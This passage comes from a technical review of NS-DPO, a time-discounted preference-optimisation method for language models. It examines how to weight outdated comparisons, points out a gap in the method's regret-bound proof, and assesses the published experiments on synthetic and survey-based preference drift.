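Using a single γ also assumes that old judgments lose their value at the same rate for every prompt and user, which seems unlikely. Opinions about political jokes may change within months, while people will presumably keep preferring correct arithmetic. Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013) allowed for different rates in *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, where they modelled a basketball team's home and away strengths as separate exponentially weighted averages of its past results. The rates they estimated from the 2009–10 NBA season correspond to half-lives of about 16 home games and 27 away games. A developer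 could likewise give each subject its own γ, but would have less data to estimate each one.

These methods use a comparison's age to estimate how outdated it is, which the variation budget only partly justifies. The distance between θ*_t and today's θ*_T is at most the sum of all the changes in between, and that sum never shrinks as t goes further back. But the distance itself doesn't have to grow with age. If preferences reverse once and otherwise stay fixed, a comparison from just before the reversal is as outdated as one from 50 steps earlier. If old preferences return, as they might with the seasons, the oldest comparisons can be the most accurate, yet discounting gives them the least weight.

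The proofs also require drift to be independent of the noise in the data. Lee and Oh explicitly fix the path of the parameters independently of the noise in the rewards, and describe this as standard in this literature. Son and colleagues' proof makes an equivalent assumption by treating label noise as independent draws around a given path. The assumption fails if a deployed model influences its users. Random errors in early comparisons then affect the model, which changes what people like, and their new tastes appear in later comparisons.

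Finally, NS-DPO aims to match present preferences. Son and colleagues chose this target deliberately, and they note that future users will interact with a model aligned to past preferences. NS-DPO doesn't forecast changes, so a model trained in January and still in use in December relies on an estimate of January's preferences. Targeting present preferences is also partly a value judgment, since recent opinions may reflect a passing panic rather than a considered change of mind.

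### Four models of drift

Which weights are best depends on what kind of change the developer expects.

| Assumed drift | Weighting it favors | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant, with few change points | Equal weights since the last change, from a restart or a window | When the last change happened |
| Bounded total variation | A discount or a window | The variation budget |
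| Random walk | An exponential discount | The size of a typical move, relative to the noise in one step's comparisons |
| Smooth change | Kernel weights, which fall off with distance from the target date | How smooth the change is |

If preferences stay constant between abrupt changes, every comparison since the last change is equally relevant to current preferences, and weighting them equally gives the least noisy estimate. As in the running example, a discount does worse than a window that starts at the change, but the developer can use it without knowing when the change happened. A bound on total variation allows both jumps and gradual movement, so it doesn't single out one set of weights. Bandit researchers have used windows, restarts and discounts under this assumption.

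The best discount factor γ depends on how one describes the drift. Lee and Oh derive one formula for γ from the path length and another from the number of change points. In one of their simulations, preferences reverse once, halfway through 5,000 rounds. If the parameter vector has length 1, this reversal is a path length of 2 or one change point. Ignoring constant factors, the path-length formula gives a half-life of about 110 rounds, and the change-point formula gives about 400. Both formulas are meant to limit the total loss over all rounds, so neither is necessarily right for a developer who cares only about the final round.

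#### Random walks

Exponential discounting has its clearest justification when preferences follow a random walk. Suppose that at every step the margin moves by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q, and that one step's comparisons measure it with error variance r. The standard way to track such a quantity is a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new measurement. Over many steps, K settles at the value that satisfies

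```
K² / (1 − K) = q / r
```

The filter then discounts past measurements exponentially, with γ = 1 − K, as the running average does with a constant α. This is exactly optimal when moves and errors are normally distributed, and approximately optimal for yes-or-no comparisons.

The best discount factor γ depends on the amount of data as well as the speed of drift, so a value that worked for one dataset may not suit a larger one. A single comparison near an even split measures the log-odds margin with a variance of about 4, so with one comparison per step, γ = 0.95 is best for a margin that typically moves by about 0.10 per step. With 100 comparisons per step and the same drift, the best γ drops to about 0.60, because a few recent steps already give a precise estimate.

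Random walks are common in the statistical literature on paired comparisons. Cattelan and colleagues report that Fahrmeir and Tutz (1994) compared random walks with a model that includes a trend, and that Knorr-Held (2000) tracked teams' abilities with an extended Kalman filter. In the same tradition, *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* interprets Elo's step size as a measure of how fast skill changes.

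The variation budget has another weakness when preferences follow a random walk. Over 100 steps with typical moves of 0.10, the path length is about 8 on average, but the margin ends up only about 0.8 from where it started. If the developer divided the same period into steps a quarter as long, the path length would double, even though the preferences would be the same.

#### Smooth change

Kernel methods assume that preferences at nearby dates are similar. To estimate scores at time t, they give less weight to comparisons further from t, and a bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall. In *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Bong, Li and colleagues (2020) assume that no win probability changes faster than some fixed rate, and that each pair of teams plays at fairly evenly spread times. They estimate the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best at each moment without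 assuming that the model is true, so in that respect their assumptions are weaker than those of Son and colleagues. But it isn't realistic to expect most preference datasets to compare every pair repeatedly, as a sports league can.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, assume that the scores are three times continuously differentiable, which is more smoothness than Bong and colleagues assume. The error due to drift then shrinks with the square of the bandwidth instead of the bandwidth itself, so they can use a wider one. With 1,000 times as much data, their best bandwidth shrinks by a factor of about 4, compared with about 10 for Bong and colleagues, ignoring logarithmic factors.

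This gain requires comparisons from both sides of the target date, t. If a margin is rising steadily, comparisons from before t make the estimate too low, those from after t make it too high, and symmetric weights cancel the two errors. Tian and colleagues prove their result for dates inside the observation period. NS-DPO estimates preferences at the end of the period, where there are no later comparisons to cancel the error, so positive weights that depend only on age leave an error proportional to h. Bong and colleagues' slower rate holds through the end of the period. With this kind of weighting, the extra smoothness therefore doesn't help a developer who wants current preferences.

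The discounted likelihood predates NS-DPO. Tian and colleagues credit McHale and Morton (2011) with a Bradley-Terry likelihood whose weights decay exponentially with time. These weights form a one-sided exponential kernel placed at the end of the data.

Even in sport, where abilities surely change, a model that allows for change doesn't always predict better than one that doesn't. Cattelan and colleagues predicted 638 games in the second half of the NBA season with a dynamic model, refitting it after each day of play. Its average Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities, was 0.421. A static model with one fixed strength per team, refitted the same way, did slightly better, at 0.409. The two were practically equal on Italian football. These results don't prove that abilities were stable, because the dynamic model used far fewer parameters and counted a win over a weak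 team as much as a win over a strong one. A season may also be too short for abilities to drift much.

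## What do the error bounds guarantee?

Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of NS-DPO that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided that total drift stays within a known variation budget. This can't be true for every kind of drift the budget permits, because preferences may change after the last comparison, and the dataset would contain no evidence of that change. A weaker result holds, in which late changes count more than early ones.

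### Learning error and tracking error

Learning error comes from the randomness of a finite number of labels, and tracking error comes from labels that people gave under earlier preferences. In the running example, γ = 0.95 gives an expected estimate of 0.48 20 steps after the reversal, when the true win probability is 0.30. The difference of 0.18 is the tracking error, and the standard error of 0.07 measures the learning error. With γ = 0.9, the tracking error falls to 0.06 but the learning error rises to 0.10. Collecting more comparisons per step reduces only the learning error.

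The proof makes this split for each comparison. Let o_i be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, and let h_i(θ) be the margin between the two responses under the parameter θ. The gap between the recorded label and the win probability under current preferences has two parts:

```
o_i − σ( h_i(θ*_T) )  =    [ o_i − σ( h_i(θ*_{t_i}) ) ]                   noise
                         + [ σ( h_i(θ*_{t_i}) ) − σ( h_i(θ*_T) ) ]       outdated preference
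```

The noise averages to zero because θ*_{t_i} is the parameter that generated the label. The outdated-preference part isn't random, and it is zero if preferences haven't changed since step t_i. The gradient of the discounted loss adds up these gaps, each multiplied by its discount and by the difference between the two responses' features. The proof bounds the sum of the noise terms and the sum of the outdated-preference terms separately. Faury and colleagues had already treated learning and tracking separately for bandits, and Son and colleagues adapt a later version of the argument from *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-Stationary Parametric Bandits* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2023).

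These sums are on the scale of probabilities. To convert them into an error in θ, the proof divides by c, the smallest slope that the logistic curve has for any permitted pair and parameter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the preprint of the paper gives

```
error  ≤   2√λ W + ( 2C₁ / (τc) ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )             learning
         + ( 16 L R m̄ / ( T (1−γ)^(3/2) ) ) · √( d m̄ / n ) · B_T        tracking
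```

Here n is the number of comparisons, m̄ is the largest number of comparisons in any one step, R is the ratio of the logistic curve's largest slope to its smallest, and C₁ is a constant. L and W cap the lengths of the feature and parameter vectors, respectively. λ is the strength of a small penalty on large parameters that the analysis adds to the loss.

γ is missing from the learning part, even though discounting makes estimates noisier, because the proof measures error relative to the discounted data. If the discounts average 0.16, for example, an error of 1 in θ counts as only about 0.4, the square root of 0.16. Heavier discounting therefore reduces the measured size of a given error as well as the effective amount of data, and the theorem has to convert the error back to its original scale at the end.

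### The NS-DPO theorem

The theorem bounds regret, meaning here the average reward that the trained model loses compared with the model that has the best parameter, θ*_T, judged by preferences at time T. The proof converts the error in θ to regret by multiplying it by a factor that grows as √(T(1−γ)), which undoes the change of unit. The factor also grows if the trained model might produce responses that the reference model rarely produced.

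With the discount factor that Son and colleagues recommend, the bound becomes

```
γ = 1 − √( B_T / (dT) )

regret = Õ( d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4) )
```

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number of comparisons per step stays within a fixed range, so n grows in proportion to T.

The exponent −1/4 follows from the effective sample size. With this γ, the effective size is about 2√(dT/B_T) steps, so it grows only as the square root of the length of the history. Sampling error falls as one over the square root of the effective sample size, which here is n^(−1/4). Standard offline methods for stationary preferences can weight all the data equally and reach n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with NS-DPO, compared with 4 times in the stationary setting. Son and colleagues compare their rate with the one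 in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which is also n^(−1/4) and applies to noisy labels with a known noise rate.

The short formula is not valid when the budget is tiny. At B_T = 0 it would give zero regret, which is impossible with finite, noisy data. The full bound avoids this problem because, as B_T approaches 0, γ approaches 1, the tracking part vanishes, and the learning part returns to n^(−1/2).

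The synthetic task has d = 8, T = 100 and a path length of π, so the formula gives

```
γ = 1 − √( π / (8 × 100) ) = 1 − 0.063 ≈ 0.94
```

This discount halves a comparison's weight about every 11 steps and leaves an effective sample size of about 31 steps, or 620 of the 2,000 comparisons. Preferences stop changing 35 steps before the end of the data, and comparisons from before then get only about 10% of the weight, so the formula gives a sensible discount here.

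The bound is far too large to serve as an estimate of the error in this task. The features of a response depend on the prompt, and at one extreme of the prompt space two of the responses differ by 15 in four of the eight features. Under the initial parameter, the margin between these responses is 60, where the slope of the logistic curve is about 10⁻²⁶. The learning and tracking parts of the bound are both proportional to one over the smallest slope, which is at least about 10²⁶. The bound can at most describe how the error changes with the amount of data.

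### Two worlds with the same data

Whether the bound can shrink to zero at all is a more basic problem. Suppose there are two prompts, each with the same two possible responses, A and B. At every step of the data, 70% of people prefer A on prompt 1 and 70% prefer B on prompt 2. Now compare two worlds:

- In the stable world, these preferences still hold at time T.
- In the reversal world, both preferences reverse between the last comparison, at step T − 1, and time T.

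Both worlds fit the theorem's assumptions. Let response A have features (1, 0) on prompt 1 and (0, 1) on prompt 2, let B have features (0, 0) on both, and let the reference model choose between A and B at random. With τ = 1, the true parameter during data collection is (0.85, −0.85). In the reversal world, it becomes (−0.85, 0.85) at time T. The parameter's entries sum to zero, the features vary in both directions, and the parameter moves by about 2.4, so a budget of that size covers both worlds.

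The comparisons have the same distribution in the two worlds, so a training method can't respond differently to them. Suppose it yields a model that produces A on prompt 1 with probability p. The best model would produce A with probability 0.70 in the stable world and 0.30 in the reversal world, and the two responses differ in reward by 0.85. The regret on prompt 1 is therefore

```
stable world:     0.85 × (0.70 − p)
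reversal world:   0.85 × (p − 0.30)
```

These add up to 0.34 for any p, so the regret is at least 0.17 in one of the worlds. The same calculation applies to prompt 2, with A and B swapped. More comparisons per step or a better γ would not help, because the argument covers every method that uses only past comparisons.

But according to the theorem, regret falls towards zero as T grows with the budget fixed at 2.4. With δ = 0.1, the bound holds with probability at least 0.8 in each world, so it holds in both for at least 60% of possible datasets. This is a contradiction once T is large enough for the bound to be below 0.17. Any theorem with the same assumptions and conclusion has this problem. Avoiding it would require a further assumption about recent drift, since a limit on total drift isn't enough.

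### The averaging step

In the preprint, the mistake is in the tracking part of the proof, between equations 62 and 63. By that point the proof has reduced the tracking error to a sum with one term for each change in preferences. Write s_t for the term that belongs to the change between steps t and t + 1, leaving out a common discount of γ^((T−1)/2). The proof writes the sum as an average of T identical copies, numbered k = 1 to T, and then uses the inequality

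```
  T   T−1                            T−1    T
  Σ    Σ   γ^((T−1)/2) · s_t   ≤   2  Σ     Σ    γ^((k−1)/2) · s_t
 k=1  t=1                            t=1  k=t+1
```

Suppose the only change occurs at the last step, t = T − 1. The left side then contains T copies of γ^((T−1)/2) · s_t, while the right side contains only two, because k can only equal T. The inequality would therefore hold only if T ≤ 2. With T = 100, the left side is 50 times the right side.

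The inequality does hold for changes that are old enough, because the right side then includes smaller values of k, which have larger discounts. With γ = 0.937 and T = 101, it holds when T − t is at least 31. The last change in the synthetic experiment has T − t = 36, so good results there are not evidence about late changes.

The averaging probably comes from the bandit proofs that Son and colleagues adapted. In those proofs, k is the round in which the algorithm makes a choice, and the aim is to bound the total error over all rounds. A change after round t can only affect rounds t + 1 to T, so summing over those values of k is correct. The NS-DPO theorem concerns a single time, T, so there is no sum over rounds to take.

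### The bound that does hold

The correct result is easiest to derive for a single pair of responses. Let p_t be the probability that A wins at step t. A weighted estimate has tracking error equal to the weighted average of p_t − p_T. Each of these differences is the sum of all the changes between t and T. Grouping the total by change instead of by comparison gives

```
tracking error = Σ_t (share of weight on step t or earlier) × (p_t − p_{t+1})
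```

Each past change adds to the tracking error in proportion to the weight still on data from before that change. The running example has one change, of 0.5. With γ = 0.95, about 35% of the weight is on data from before the change, which gives the tracking error of 0.18. If the change comes after the last comparison, all the weight is on older data, so the full change is added to the error whether the developer uses a discount, a window or a restart.

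For a log-linear model with several features, a similar result comes from stopping the preprint's proof just before the averaging step. Apart from constants, the tracking part of the regret is at most

```
√d · Σ_t γ^((T−1−t)/2) · ‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖
```

The exponent here is half of what the single-pair formula would give, so the influence of old changes on the bound decays half as fast. In the synthetic task, this influence halves after about 21 steps instead of 11. The most recent change has a factor of 1, as it must because of the two worlds.

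This sum can still shrink to zero under extra conditions. One is that drift is spread evenly, with each step contributing at most B_T/T. With the recommended γ, the tracking part is then at most about 2d√(B_T/T), which falls faster than the learning part, so the theorem's rate holds if the rest of the proof is sound. The sum also shrinks to zero if preferences stop changing long enough before T. Because the recommended half-life grows with √T, this period without changes has to grow somewhat faster than √T.

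Developers can't check either condition for the time after their last comparison. If a company stops collecting comparisons in March and releases the model in June, all three months of drift add to the model's error on its first day. Collecting a few comparisons just before release would reveal more about current preferences than any adjustment to γ, although these would also go out of date eventually.

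### Why a budget is enough for bandits

Bandit researchers usually bound dynamic regret, the total that an algorithm loses over T rounds compared with the best choice in each round. A change just before the last round can make that round's choice a poor one but adds little to the total.

Suppose the algorithm estimates rewards from a window of w rounds. A change in preferences distorts at most the next w estimates, so the tracking error over the whole run is at most about B_T · w. The learning error is about 1/√w per round, or T/√w in total. The best window balances the two:

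```
B_T · w = T / √w     →     w = (T / B_T)^(2/3)

total error ≈ B_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3)
```

With B_T = 1 and T = 1,000, ignoring constants, the window is 100 rounds and the average error is about 0.1 per round. With a million rounds, the average error falls to about 0.01. But the error in the final round can be as large as the whole budget, 1, if the change happens just before it. The calculation is the same for restarts and discounts. Restarting every w rounds also limits the effect of a change to w rounds, and under a discount the effects on later rounds add up to 1/(1 − γ) times the change.

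A developer who retrains and releases a model after every time step is in a similar position. With γ = 0.937, a sudden change adds as much total error as about 16 releases that miss the change completely. This error is averaged over a long series of releases, so the average release can still be good. The averaging doesn't protect a developer who trains one model and deploys it for a year.

In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) analyzed discounting and windowing when reward distributions stay constant between abrupt changes. They proved that the total regret of both methods grows roughly as the square root of the product of T, the number of rounds, and the number of changes. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve much slower growth in T.

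Later papers used a variation budget and let the options share features, as responses do in the NS-DPO analysis. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) used a sliding window. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) used a discount. *A Simple Approach for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used restarts. All three reported a bound that grows as B_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the same rate as the simple calculation above.

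Dueling bandits are closer to preference data, because the algorithm picks two items in each round and observes only which one wins. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* bounds regret for K items over T rounds. The bound grows as √(SKT) when preferences switch S times, and as V_T^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when V_T measures continuous variation. These bounds also cover total regret over all rounds, not the accuracy of the estimates in the last round.

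### A flaw in the linear proofs

The early proofs of the bounds for linear bandits contain a mistake, which Zhao and Zhang (2021) described in *Non-stationary Linear Bandits Revisited*. With a single feature, a change in the true parameter shifts the estimate's error by the change times the share of weight on older data. That share can't exceed 1, so the shift can't be larger than the change itself. With several features, the matrix V⁻¹M replaces the share, where V summarizes all the data and M only the data from before the change. The early proofs relied on the claim that multiplying by this matrix can't make a vector longer, because its eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. That would follow if the matrix were symmetric, but it usually isn't.

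An example with two noiseless measurements shows the problem. Suppose the true parameter starts at (0, 0), and a measurement of its first entry gives 0. The parameter then moves to (1, 0), and a measurement of the first entry plus a tenth of the second gives 1. The only parameter that fits both results is (0, 10), which is about 10 away from the truth although the parameter moved by only 1. Discounting the old measurement doesn't help, because (0, 10) fits both measurements exactly and so is still the best fit whatever their weights.

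Something similar could happen with preferences. If recent comparisons differ mainly in formality and hardly at all in length, a new preference for formal answers could appear in the model as a strong preference for long ones. Son and colleagues assume that prompts and responses have the same distribution at every step, which makes this much less likely. Their proof also avoids the false claim about V⁻¹M by measuring error relative to the discounted data, but this halves the exponent in the tracking bound.

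Zhao and Zhang repaired the proofs for linear models without changing the algorithms, but the corrected bound is weaker. For models with a logistic or similar curve, Faury and colleagues matched the original rate for linear models under a condition on the shape of the set of options. Without that condition, they proved a slower rate, which Wang and colleagues later improved. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of features. Its last column assumes T = 1,000,000 and either one abrupt change or B_T = 1.

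| Result | Method | Total regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garivier and Moulines, separate options | Discount or window | √(T × number of changes) | 0.001 |
| Linear bandits, original proofs | Window, discount or restart | B_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Linear bandits, as corrected by Zhao and Zhang | Window, discount or restart | B_T^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Faury and colleagues, general case | Discount | B_T^(1/5) · T^(4/5) | 0.06 |
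| Wang and colleagues, same models | Discount | B_T^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 0.03 |

Dividing the bound of Wang and colleagues by T gives an average of (B_T/T)^(1/4) per round, which depends on the amount of data in the same way as the bound in the NS-DPO theorem. The rate claimed in that theorem therefore applies to one particular time step, while the bandit proofs establish it only as an average over many.

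### What the theory leaves out

Even a corrected theorem would apply only to log-linear models with fixed features. For these models the loss is convex, so training can find the best parameter, which is the one the proof is about. Training a neural language model isn't guaranteed to find the best parameters. In their language model experiments, Son and colleagues also used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices inside the network, so the features changed during training. These changes can help the model express new preferences, but they can also alter its answers on subjects that the recent comparisons don't cover.

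The estimator in the proof also differs from the one developers would run. When a dataset contains only one judgment of a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin for that pair grows, so the best fit may be infinite. The analysis prevents this by penalizing large parameters. If the fitted parameter is still outside the allowed range, the analysis replaces it with the closest permitted one under a suitable distance measure. The NS-DPO loss includes neither the penalty nor this correction, so in practice the size of the margins depends partly on when training stops.

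Finally, setting γ to the recommended value requires knowing B_T. *ANACONDA*, a paper on dueling bandits, calls the equivalent requirement in earlier work "a very impractical assumption", and bandit researchers have since found algorithms that don't need it. The same paper objects to measures that count every change in preferences, since a change between two poor options needn't affect which option is best. This objection is weaker for language models, because a model trained with DPO can sometimes produce its second- or third-ranked response, so the relative probabilities of those responses matter too.

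Son and colleagues didn't use the theorem's formula to choose γ in their language model experiments. They set γ = 0.95 for two datasets. For the third, they calculated γ from the date of the change point, which they knew because they had created the drift themselves.

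## How well have the methods worked in experiments?

Experiments can test how well NS-DPO works in practice despite the gap in the theorem's proof. In their preprint, Son and colleagues report one experiment on a log-linear model and three on a language model. When preferences had changed substantially, NS-DPO predicted current preferences better than ordinary DPO in all four experiments, by up to 20 percentage points. But the researchers constructed all of the drift themselves, and in most cases they made it much larger than any drift measured in studies of real comparisons.

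### A synthetic test

In the first experiment, each prompt was a random point with four coordinates, and there were 16 possible responses. Son and colleagues drew 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps and tested the models on 100 more from step 101. The true parameter turned gradually from its old value to its new one during the middle third of the data. They compared DPO, NS-DPO, and SW-DPO with windows of 33 and 50 steps, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

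Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward. NS-DPO's reward accuracy ended above 80%. SW-DPO reached a similar accuracy later in training, while DPO did clearly worse.

Pooling is especially harmful in this task. Under the old parameter, the higher-numbered response is more likely to win for half of all prompts and the lower-numbered one for the other half. Under the new parameter, the lower-numbered response is more likely to win for every prompt. A model that had learned the old preferences perfectly would therefore rank only about half of the test pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The old preferences are also far stronger, with an average margin between two random responses of about 6, compared with about 0.5 or less under the new parameter. A model that kept even a tenth of the old parameter could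 get many pairs wrong as a result.

NS-DPO reached its final accuracy in fewer training steps than SW-DPO, even when the window was 33 time steps long and so contained no outdated comparisons. Son and colleagues attribute this to the information in older comparisons, which a window discards. This explanation is doubtful because comparisons outside the window have only about 3% of the total weight with γ = 0.9, and practically none with γ = 0.7. The difference might instead come from how the researchers normalized the gradients. Since both methods end at about the same accuracy, the experiment gives a developer who can finish training little reason to prefer a discount to a well-chosen window.

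### Opinions that move between countries

The three other experiments use Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters. The first starts from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions about global issues that records how people in different countries answered. Son and colleagues calculated the probability that one answer beats another by dividing its share of responses by the two answers' combined share. If 45% of a country's respondents chose A and 15% chose B, A beats B with probability 0.75.

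In each of three datasets of about 10,000 comparisons, the labels follow American opinion for the first 33 steps, then shift gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, which they follow for the last 33. The test questions don't appear in the training data. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO reached a reward accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for the stationary methods, DPO and IPO. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss that keeps margins from growing without limit. Elsewhere, the preprint reports a gap of nearly 10 points between NS-DPO and the stationary methods.

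Even a 10-point gap would mean that NS-DPO ranked about a third of the pairs incorrectly. These errors don't necessarily come from the discount, because the model had to infer German opinion on one question from German opinion on others. If the test labels were random draws like the training labels, some errors would also be unavoidable. For example, when A wins with probability 0.75, a model that always picks A is wrong 25% of the time.

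The researchers' data selection probably increased the gap. They kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. This ensured that there was drift to detect, but it removed questions on which the countries agree, which a real dataset would also contain. For those questions, the old comparisons would still be accurate, and discounting them would only lose information.

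### Writing the time step into the prompt

Son and colleagues also tested tDPO, which adds the time step to the prompt and then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. In the GlobalOpinionQA experiment, it did about as well as DPO. In principle, a model trained this way could learn which preferences held at which time. Old comparisons could then keep their full weight without misleading the model about the present, and the developer wouldn't have to choose γ.

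There are at least two plausible reasons. First, both responses in a comparison share the same prompt, so if the step number changes their implicit rewards equally, the change cancels in the loss. The number helps only if the model learns, from about 100 comparisons per step, that the number affects which response is better. Second, the model must extrapolate, because the test comparisons come from step 101, which never appears in training.

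This result comes from testing one fairly small model with one way of describing time. A calendar date might work better than an arbitrary step number, because a language model may already associate particular years with events and attitudes.

### Switching from one reward model to another

For the next experiment, Son and colleagues took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and assigned each of 10,000 training comparisons to a random time step. One reward model, PairRM, labeled the comparisons before the change point, which was step 51, 66 or 81. Another, ArmoRM, labeled the comparisons from that step on, including the 500 test comparisons. The researchers also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagree, from 50% to 100%.

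An old label is misleading only if the two reward models disagree about the pair. Multiplying the share of disagreement by the share of weight on old data therefore shows how much of the total weight contradicts current preferences:

| Switch at step | Disagreement | Misleading weight, DPO | Misleading weight, NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 51 | 100% | 50% | 7% |
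| 66 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| 66 | 100% | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 81 | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 81 | 100% | 80% | 35% |

In most of the results, DPO became less accurate as disagreement increased, and it fell further behind NS-DPO as the preference switch moved closer to the present. When disagreement was high and the switch was late, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points.

Son and colleagues report, though, that the two methods performed about equally when disagreement was 70% or less. Based on the table, NS-DPO should have a clear advantage when the switch comes at step 81, because more than half of the weight in DPO is then misleading. One possible explanation is that the reward models tend to agree on pairs where one response is clearly better, and that the model learns more from these pairs than from close calls. If so, DPO can tolerate more outdated labels than a simple count suggests,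 at least when many old judgments are still correct.

The test set is large enough to establish the biggest gaps between methods. With 500 comparisons, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point difference. But two methods that score the same could still differ by a few points.

Son and colleagues call NS-DPO robust here because its accuracy stayed above 50%. This is a low standard, since random guessing would also get about half of the pairs right. The task itself may be hard. At 100% disagreement, the training data consists entirely of pairs that two reward models rank in opposite order, and many of these are probably close calls.

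### From helpfulness to safety

The last experiment uses prompts from the harmlessness part of the Helpful-Harmless dataset, where the most helpful answer is often unsafe. ArmoRM scores each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The preferred response is the one with the higher helpfulness score before the change point and the one with the higher safety score afterwards. Son and colleagues used 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing, and ran versions in which the two scores rank the responses differently in 70%, 80% or 90% of pairs.

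Of the three language model experiments, this one most resembles something developers do. A company that revises its labelling guidelines, as Ouyang and colleagues did, can suddenly change which response counts as better in many pairs. NS-DPO again did better than DPO and IPO, and its advantage was larger when the switch was more recent.

However, NS-DPO had information that the other methods lacked, because the formula for its discount factor used the true change point, t_cp:

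```
γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_cp)
```

This gives γ = 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and γ = 0.76 for a switch at step 81. In both cases, the comparisons from before the switch together have less than 1% of the total weight. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the other two language model experiments, they would have 35% of the weight after a switch at step 81. The results therefore show how well NS-DPO can do when the developer already knows when preferences changed.

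A developer with that knowledge could drop the older comparisons and run DPO on the rest. For a switch at step 81, this would leave about 3,000 comparisons, none of them outdated. NS-DPO with γ = 0.76 has an effective sample size of only about 1,100, because it also discounts comparisons made soon after the switch. Training on the newest comparisons alone might therefore have matched or beaten NS-DPO. The preprint includes no such test, because SW-DPO appears only in the synthetic experiment. The language model results support giving less weight to old data, but they don't show that an exponential discount works better than a window.

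#### Gradual change

In another version of the experiment, the score is meant to shift gradually from helpfulness to safety during the middle third of the data. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO beat DPO's accuracy by more than 10 points, although the exact result depended on γ.

The preprint's formula for this slide appears to contain a mistake. With r₀ for the helpfulness score and r₁ for the safety score, the formula for steps 33 to 65 reads

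```
r = r₀ · (t − 33)/33  +  r₁ · ( 1 − (t − 33)/33 )
```

At t = 33 the formula gives r₁, so the labels would jump from helpfulness to safety. They would then move gradually back towards helpfulness until step 65 and jump to safety again at step 66. The researchers may have swapped the two weights only in the written formula. If their code also swapped them, this experiment tested two sudden switches with a gradual return between them. The GlobalOpinionQA experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence about gradual change.

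### What reward accuracy doesn't measure

All three language model experiments measure reward accuracy, which concerns how a model ranks two existing responses, not what it would write. If training makes the preferred response half as likely as before and the rejected response a quarter as likely, reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. But the model now produces both responses less often and other responses more often, and reward accuracy doesn't measure whether those other responses are better or worse.

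The fine-tuning stage gave old and new responses equal weight, which is a practical concern. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed during training. Supervised fine-tuning generally set these stances, and later preference optimization on UltraFeedback and Helpful-Harmless data barely changed them. The study didn't involve outdated labels or time-discounted losses, but if the same holds for NS-DPO, outdated preferences from fine-tuning could persist in the model's answers.

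A more direct test would have people, or at least the current reward model, judge new responses from the models trained with DPO and NS-DPO. It should also include a version that discounts the fine-tuning data, to show how much of any remaining error comes from fine-tuning.

The reward models are another simplification, because each applies the same standard throughout a period, while real labellers disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. This random variation does more harm when the effective sample is small, so it could reduce the benefit of heavy discounting. Because the time steps were random, old and new comparisons also involved the same kinds of prompts and responses. In a real dataset, older comparisons would often be between responses from weaker models, so discounting them would also shift training towards the kind of text that newer models produce.

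Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it. The loss weights are calculated the same way for any model, so a newer one would still be trained on conflicting labels. But the newer model's size and earlier training could affect how much it learns from a few recent comparisons and whether it can use a time step in the prompt. The accuracy gaps measured on Llama-2 are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would gain today.

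### Is real drift large enough to matter?

NS-DPO is now a well-known way to handle preference drift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes drift as a significant challenge for DPO and presents NS-DPO as a way to address it. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) lists the method among improvements to DPO. These descriptions are not independent evidence that it works. It is unclear whether other researchers have replicated the experiments or compared newer methods with NS-DPO under the same conditions.

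Other researchers have addressed changing preferences without using dates. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, name evolving cultural trends as one of several reasons why users' preferences may differ from those in the training data. Distributionally robust methods generally minimize the worst loss over a range of preference distributions close to the observed one. This helps when a developer doesn't know how preferences will differ, but it can't replace information about the direction of a change. In the running example, pooling puts A's win probability at 0.70 when the current value is 0.30. A method that protected against every value from 0.30 upwards would choose 0.50, where its worst loss is lowest. It would then favor neither option, even though people now prefer B.

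The more important gap in the evidence concerns natural drift. In the UltraFeedback experiments, at least half of the old labels contradict the current ones. Preferences seem to have changed much less, at least on average, in the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied. How often the stronger model won probably changed by no more than 1.9 percentage points over 7.4 months.

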